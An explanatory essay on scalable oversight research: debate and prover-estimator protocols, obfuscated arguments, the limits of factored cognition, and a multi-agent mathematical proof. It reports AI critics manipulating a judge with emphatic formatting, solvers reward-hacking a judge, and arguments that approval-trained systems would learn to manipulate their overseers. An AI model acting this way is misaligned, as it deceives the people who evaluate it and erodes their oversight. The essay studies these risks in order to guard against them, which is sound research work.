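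The original theory of debate showed that a judge with limited time could settle questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify, which is much less than researchers had hoped.

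### The same flaw in iterated amplification

In a reply to a comment, Barnes described an equivalent problem for iterated amplification, even though it has no opponent. A person may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and get a wrong answer from a tree that looks just like a good one.

Suppose a person asks the model whether a huge number has factors in each of two ranges. The model also trains on questions about much smaller ranges. These hardly ever contain a factor, so it learns to answer "no" and is nearly always right. The answer for a larger range is based on the answers for the two smaller ranges within it, so it is also "no", and so on up the tree. The person at the root sees two "no" answers and concludes that the number is prime.

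That conclusion follows from the two answers, and a real prime would have produced the same two answers. The person sees only the top level, so finding the mistake could require unpacking the entire tree. This can happen even if everyone in the tree is honest. Asking for a quick primality test as well would expose a contradiction, but someone has to think of asking for one, and many questions have no such test.

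### Letting the opponent be unsure

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides the problem. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The 2026 version of the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question with yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
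2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it makes the current claim true or false. This shows whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his earlier one, and Alice is rewarded for having named the direction of any inconsistency.
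5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong. It becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly.

Let p be Bob's earlier estimate for the current claim, and let v be 1 if the draw or the person makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. Let a be 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". With k rounds still to come, Alice's reward is

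a × (v − p) / ρᵏ

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 90% chance of being true, Alice called this too high, and Bob's estimates for the subclaims imply a chance of only 30%. Alice then gains 0.6/ρᵏ on average.

If Bob lies about a true claim, he must eventually either contradict himself or disagree with the person at the end. An honest Alice can follow the error down the tree, and because later rounds count for more, catching him makes up for what she lost earlier.

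Now suppose Alice splits a composite number's possible factors into ten ranges and lies that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice picks a range and says that 10% is too high. If a judge could settle this at once, Alice would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the other, so her average gain would be zero. To gain on average from Bob's uncertainty, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

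Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of division. First, if Alice answers honestly, knows the answers to all her subclaims and divides the problem in a suitably stable way, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹

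Lying therefore lowers Alice's reward. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each division, so each division can contain only a few.

The second result shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy step by step using the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. The strategy also depends on what Alice does, so the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Irving added in an online discussion that Bob must know what Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of the same model. A much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

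### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

The first result requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the errors are related. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem, and the 2026 version corrects that error.

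Suppose an argument concludes that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To reject the conclusion with certainty, Bob has to give the supporting studies an average 25% chance of being wrong, and an honest Alice can easily show that this is too high. The argument is stable with ρ = 4.

| The conclusion holds if | What Alice claims | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
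|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of 90 studies support it | 60 do | 15 | 4 |
| More than half of 99 papers support it | 50 do | 1 | 50 |
| All 100 steps of a proof are right | All 100 are | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. This lets him reject the conclusion completely. If the proof is honest, he is only 1% off on each step, so Alice can win very little from him. If the proof is obfuscated, his estimates are reasonable. The protocol can't distinguish these cases efficiently, so it errs on the side of rejecting both.

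A higher ρ also increases the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal, which is roughly ρᵈ. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 10 billion if ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### How much does this change?

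Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) emphasised in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument, people may miss a true answer, but she still has no incentive to lie.

Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. People could always have stayed safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but they would have had to ignore many honest arguments too. Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The protocol's stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

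Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, since they may not have realised that the problem threatens only a protocol's usefulness. Irving agreed with Barnes's initial assessment and said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

They mostly agree about what the theorem shows, but it remains uncertain how often a true and important conclusion has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that an argument is stable if it has enough independent evidence, though they didn't know whether people could recognise independence. An argument based on ten papers that share one hidden assumption would look stable even though it isn't. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in 2020 might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.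 But Barnes also mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without being shown any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across a vast amount of text, and there may be no short argument that would convince a person the translation is right.

Pfau proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could present a correct proof that differs from the book's. The honest debater would then have to explain why the textbook's author probably chose a different proof, and it is unclear what independent evidence could support that explanation.

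A later theoretical result supports Barnes's view that the restriction is serious. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If a few errors could too easily overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim.

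If Alice's conclusion is false, each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting a false subclaim. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 in one debate and more than 99% over 300 debates. By comparison, the full tree has 970,299 leaves if each claim rests on 99 papers or smaller claims. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

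Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. The number of checks needed to reliably find a single flaw grows in proportion to the number of separate steps a conclusion depends on, so with 100 steps, such a protocol saves little over checking them all. A better protocol would have to use further knowledge about how people judge or about the structure of the problem. Mathematicians may use such knowledge when they find a flaw in a long proof by recognising which lemma looks wrong, but nobody has turned this into a general protocol.

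### Training debaters

Debate can improve training when the judge reads everything. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a third judged them. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's true accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding the critic made accuracy level off above that earlier peak, which closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

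The critic also learned to manipulate the judge, using bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution was catastrophically flawed. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments that didn't limit the length of its criticism, so the researchers had to add a limit. The judge saw the whole transcript, so these debates didn't test whether a flaw can go unnoticed in a part of the tree that nobody examines.

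*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues its case without an opponent. On code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on reading questions about long passages, and used larger models to judge the final claims. The training didn't work. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover hardly changed and usually lost. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%.

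Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach a model. That may be part of the reason, but models that can't write relevant subclaims would fail under almost any protocol. The estimator also learned directly from the judge's labels instead of from the protocol's rewards, and the trees were too shallow for obfuscation to matter much. Guan and Hou recommend getting ordinary debates to work before testing deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws.

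## Is some thinking impossible to divide?

A hidden flaw can spoil a task tree even when a good tree exists. Some critics of factored cognition also doubt that every hard problem has a good tree.

In one artificial case, thinking certainly can't be divided. In 2016 Christiano imagined a person whose brain stores a random function. Someone reads out a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit per second, and the person replies with 0 or 1. The replies follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to ask the person. Copies of this person who work for 15 minutes each can hear at most 900 digits. Recording their replies to every sequence they can hear wouldn't help anyone predict the reply to a sequence of 901 digits. So no number of these copies can answer a question that one of them could answer with one more second.

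Christiano thought how much this matters depends on what the function contains. If it is only noise, nobody needs it. If it contains details of the person's values, an AI could probably manage without them for a while, as long as it knew that people want to avoid disasters and stay in control. The worst case is that it contains knowledge of how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI with this knowledge could outcompete the tree. Real expertise isn't random, so workers may be able to pass much of it on in pieces, and the objections are mostly about how much they would lose.

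### Halfway through a textbook

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, raised one of the strongest objections himself in a 2018 talk. Suppose the problem is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. Someone who has read that far has built up concepts and habits by solving many simpler exercises, which makes this one manageable. The workers in the tree have none of this background, because each has only 15 minutes and has never opened the book. They would have to replace this gradual, mostly unspoken learning with explicit notes, and Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how they would do that.

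Stuhlmüller suggested that workers start by recording the meaning of each statement in the relevant chapters as a structure of pointers to the meanings of its parts. Later workers could then ask whether one statement implies another without having studied the subject. He acknowledged that this resembles early AI research, which tried and failed to write intelligence down as explicit rules. He hoped to succeed because the tree of subtasks can be enormously wasteful if a trained model eventually replaces it.

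Finding a way to divide a task may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Stuhlmüller also considered how workers could tell whether two sentences contradict each other when no worker knows the language. They might build each sentence's meaning from the meanings of all the pairs of phrases in it. He expected that finding the right way to do this would be much harder than judging the sentences is for someone who speaks the language.

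His most general answer was to spend more of the tree's effort on choosing a method. With a larger budget, workers could also ask how to search for methods, and might end up with a completely different method. But some worker still has to recognise a good approach to a subject they don't understand.

Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would fail to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who were new to the material and had at most 30 minutes each. Shah also didn't expect a small group to succeed without further tricks, but he didn't think its failure would refute iterated amplification. He pointed to Ought's plans for larger trees, which would automate some of the dividing and store answers for reuse. For example, once a few workers had figured out what a derivative is, nobody would have to do it again. But later workers would still have to absorb the stored explanation,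 and a concept that takes a student a week to learn may not be learnable in 15 minutes, however good the explanation.

The objection is much weaker when someone else has already solved the exercise. Harth took an exercise from a linear algebra textbook, which he had solved earlier, and split his proof into seven claims. One of them is

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + 1/2)² + 3/4

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what λ stands for or what the exercise is about. Checking another claim only requires looking up a theorem, and just two claims require an explanation of concepts from the field. This supports the weak form of the factored cognition hypothesis, in which people only have to check the parts. But Harth had studied the subject before writing the proof.

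### Does ordinary thinking already work this way?

Harth also conjectured that people understand things by dividing problems in the first place, which seems to favour the hypothesis. To multiply 12 by 17 in their heads, most people work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Similarly, someone who has no good idea for a friend's present may ask what the friend enjoys, or what she has complained about lately. If all long thinking consists of short steps like these, a tree of workers does nothing fundamentally different from one person thinking.

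The evidence for this is mostly introspection, which shows the results of each step but not how the brain produced them. Even if the conjecture is right, one person's steps share a memory, and each answer can change what the person asks next. Harth thought this was where a tree falls short. His explanation was that people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it, so each answer might increase their understanding by a fraction c of what they already have. After t questions, it has grown by a factor of

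(1 + c)ᵗ

If a worker has time for 60 questions and each answer increases their understanding by 10%, their understanding grows by a factor of about 300. Someone who thinks for decades might gain only a thousandth as much from each answer but ask a million questions, and their understanding would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model the number of questions matters far more than how much each answer adds. Above some level of difficulty, a worker would run out of time even if every answer from below were perfect. Harth argued that asking the tree for the best questions doesn't solve this, because finding them is about as hard as solving the problem.

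Workers can get around the limit on rounds by handing over their notes. Christiano and colleagues point out that each copy can start when the previous one has finished, so a chain of workers could ask a million questions in turn. The notes then have to contain everything a single thinker would remember. This was the weak point in Ought's relay, where some players spent their whole turn reading.

Notes also leave out things that nobody yet knows are important. A central concept in Harth's own series began as a footnote to another topic. A worker asked only about that topic would probably have reported the answer and dropped the footnote.

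### Lawyers, lasers and bureaucracies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote a deliberately one-sided attack on dividing problems, which he presented as his gut reaction rather than his considered view. He thought experience in ordinary workplaces had already settled the matter. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, he argued, but bureaucracies work badly because there are few good ways to split up work and few people who can coordinate the parts.

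One of his examples is a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the contract has to achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract than one person who understood both. People have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to solve this problem, but he didn't think they had found a good general solution.

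This comparison sets a high standard because it assumes someone understands everything relevant. For a task beyond human scale, there may be no such person, and the owner and lawyer together may be the best option. But the comparison shows that dividing a task can lower quality even when both sides are competent and want the same thing.

A commenter who had worked on engineering teams argued that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only if they constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customers need something slightly different. A worker who sees only the laser will keep trying to improve it. In the commenter's experience, replacing ten such people with 100 who each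 spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

Wentworth conceded that some work divides very well, as it does on assembly lines and in competitive markets where many firms make interchangeable products. He was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the physical world. But a general method for aligning AI has to handle every subproblem it meets, and he argued that a single subproblem that people can't divide could make it fail. If people can divide 99% of subproblems, the chance that they can divide all 300 in a project is about 5%, assuming the 300 are chosen independently.

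That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a subproblem that nobody can divide does no harm if it is small enough for one worker to solve whole, or if another way of dividing the original problem avoids it. Wentworth's argument depends on subproblems that are too large for any worker, indivisible and unavoidable. The laser example suggests that such subproblems could be common, since the engineers often had to think about several parts of the design at once.

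### Would copies of one person do better?

Wei Dai thought Wentworth had relied too much on human organisations. Their members have different interests, while copies of one person would have the same goals. Organisations also have to economise on staff, whereas a tree could add coordinators almost for free. In the economic theories Dai knew, most of the inefficiency of firms and markets comes from conflicting interests.

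Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and didn't fight over credit, yet still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone who shares your goals may still not know how much time and effort your work takes. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaways and walks. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked but had to pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The charge saved time by summing up in one number the harm a risk could do to everybody else. It wasn't needed to prevent cheating, because the residents trusted each other to report their risks honestly.

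Dai accepted that finding out such costs takes work, but said that a tree with unlimited free labour can do a lot of it. He was sceptical of HCH himself and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. Shah added that one model plays every role in the tree, so developers have to work out a good way of cooperating only once, while a human organisation has to train each new member. Wentworth accepted this point, but thought that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it.

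Shah and Wentworth disagreed more about the effect of size. If each copy asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Shah thought a group that large could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that nobody had given a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

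Wentworth also described a problem that would remain even if the workers shared the same goals. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each worker above passes it up. If one reply in 10,000 is like this, a tree of a billion workers produces 100,000 such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that workers were most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is honest. Frequent experiments would help, because a false message would fail a test however persuasive it was, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree whose workers could run them.

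Shah imagined that a group of his own copies would do much better than he could alone, and Wentworth then imagined a group of his. He thought his copies would refuse to work as a bureaucracy, but that a small team of them would do far better than he does. His objection is therefore mostly to large trees of isolated workers.

### A method that no worker understands

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that limited workers could together form a more capable mind that remained under control. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* presents his 2018 objections and Christiano's replies.

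Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day. They are clever but know only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how quickly a slope is changing. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday analogy that would let someone use the method in a design without understanding calculus. The workers could get there by carrying out the steps of a program smarter than they are, like people looking up symbols for a Turing machine. But then their good intentions would make no difference, because none of them could tell whether the program was using the method for good or harm.

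According to the objection, workers in the tree who have to understand what they are doing can't get as far as the method, but if they don't have to understand it, nothing guarantees that the result reflects what they want. Yudkowsky added that a system much smarter than its workers and trained to win their approval would probably learn to manipulate them.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search. For example, workers might generate a million reports on a transit design and keep the one that other workers rate most highly, which could easily be the most manipulative. But he thought such harm comes from particular kinds of optimization, not merely from the fact that nobody sees the whole. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, then combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such optimization.

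This answers the worry about intentions better than the worry about ability, since a tree could avoid every harmful search and still never invent anything. Christiano called the dispute over ability "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. He thought a tree could do things he considered even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky expected good things from a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. Much of their disagreement was therefore about the one-day limit, which Christiano had adopted because collecting enough examples of people working for a month would be too expensive.

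*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses the problem of insight using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a type of formula, that solves the puzzle for streets of any length. When a friend asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

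A tree could solve the puzzle as stated. If x is the number of the house, the condition works out to

x² = n(n + 1)/2

If 451 workers each tried one value of n, the one with n = 288 would find that x = 204, but none of them would discover the general formula. A tree of workers could check the formula once someone proposed it. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, so explicit steps are enough to verify his work, but it is much less clear that such steps could have produced it.

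This matters for supervising an AI that reasons as Ramanujan did, because Christiano wanted the tree to know everything that such an AI knows. One commenter guessed that the tree would have to study the AI, work out why its methods succeed and then use them itself. That might take far more effort than the AI's own reasoning, since understanding a convoluted program can be much harder than running it. Another suggested a lower standard: the tree rejects any reasoning it can't understand with a reasonable amount of effort. That would be safer, but it would lose many of the insights that make such an AI useful.

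### Is it enough for dividing to help a little?

Christiano and colleagues had an answer to much of this. At each stage of iterated amplification, a person and several copies of the model only have to do better than one copy alone; their tree of subtasks doesn't have to match an expert who thinks for years. If ten copies together do just 10% better, the model can learn from their answers, and the next round begins with a better model. By this standard, it doesn't matter that organisations are wasteful. One commenter on Wentworth's post guessed that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people produce ten times as much as one. Even that poor return on labour would be more than enough for training.

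Whether small gains add up to large ones depends on what happens between rounds. The table uses invented numbers and starts with an ability of 1.

| Gain from working together, per round | Loss when the model learns the result | Ability after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.6 | 117 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 10% at first, then half as much each round | None | 1.2 | 1.2 |

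If the model loses the same percentage in each round as it gains, it ends each round slightly worse. Shrinking gains are just as serious, because the model improves in every round but never gets more than about 21% better than at the start. So "helping at all" must mean helping enough to outweigh the losses, and continuing to help as the questions get harder.

Christiano had already described this kind of stall in 2016 and called it an obstruction. An obstruction divides all possible models into a weaker set and a stronger set, where no model in the weaker set can reach the stronger one with help from its copies. The random function is one example, since a tree of 15-minute workers never gets from 900 digits to 901. A single obstruction stops progress, even if the earlier rounds went well.

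Yudkowsky used Go to show how this training could stall. He imagined a network that chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to where the first one is after 100 steps, then let it run for another 200. Repeating this reaches the best moves sooner, but those moves are no better than the first network would eventually have found. Programs like AlphaGo escape this limit because they learn from who wins each game. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a serious problem, because he expected even people with little time to arrive at good enough answers eventually.

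The 2018 experiment fits his optimism, since the model progressed in small steps from squares to 63rd powers with only slight losses. But the program that divided the questions used a rule that works equally well for any power, so the experiment couldn't have run into an obstruction. For real problems, the size of the gain is also hard to observe, because without an outside check, a group that has become 10% more convincing looks much like one that has become 10% more accurate.

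### Ten thousand agents and a proof

In September 2026, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

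The result counts against the idea that groups of copies inevitably become less effective as they grow. The agents ran on the same model, shared a goal and exchanged messages on a scale few human organisations could manage, and they still found a correct answer to a problem that generations of experts had failed to solve. The result also shows that very hard thinking can take place in a group with thousands of members.

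It is much weaker evidence for factored cognition, because the agents weren't limited to small pieces. A worker in one of Ought's trees had a few minutes and saw a single question, whereas these agents knew the problem they were working on, could look things up in a stored copy of the internet, and could run code. They wrote about 130 billion tokens in total. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens, as much text as in 100 novels. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for about every 48,000 tokens, so most of the thinking probably happened within individual agents.

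OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later, staff used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and the group that found the proof had received such guidance. So people who could see all of the work made some of the most important decisions about how to divide it.

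OpenAI reported no comparison with a single agent that had the same computing budget, and it switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, so the size of the group may have mattered less than the strength of each member. One agent may also have had the crucial idea while the others mainly explored dead ends, much as one strong programmer reportedly solved some of the puzzles in Ought's relay. A large group would still be useful in that case, but for trying many approaches rather than for dividing the thinking.

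Mathematics also provides the kind of outside check that Wentworth wanted. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it, which would have caught even a persuasive mistake. Agents comparing two transit designs would have no proof checker, so a convincing mistake could spread to all 10,000 of them.
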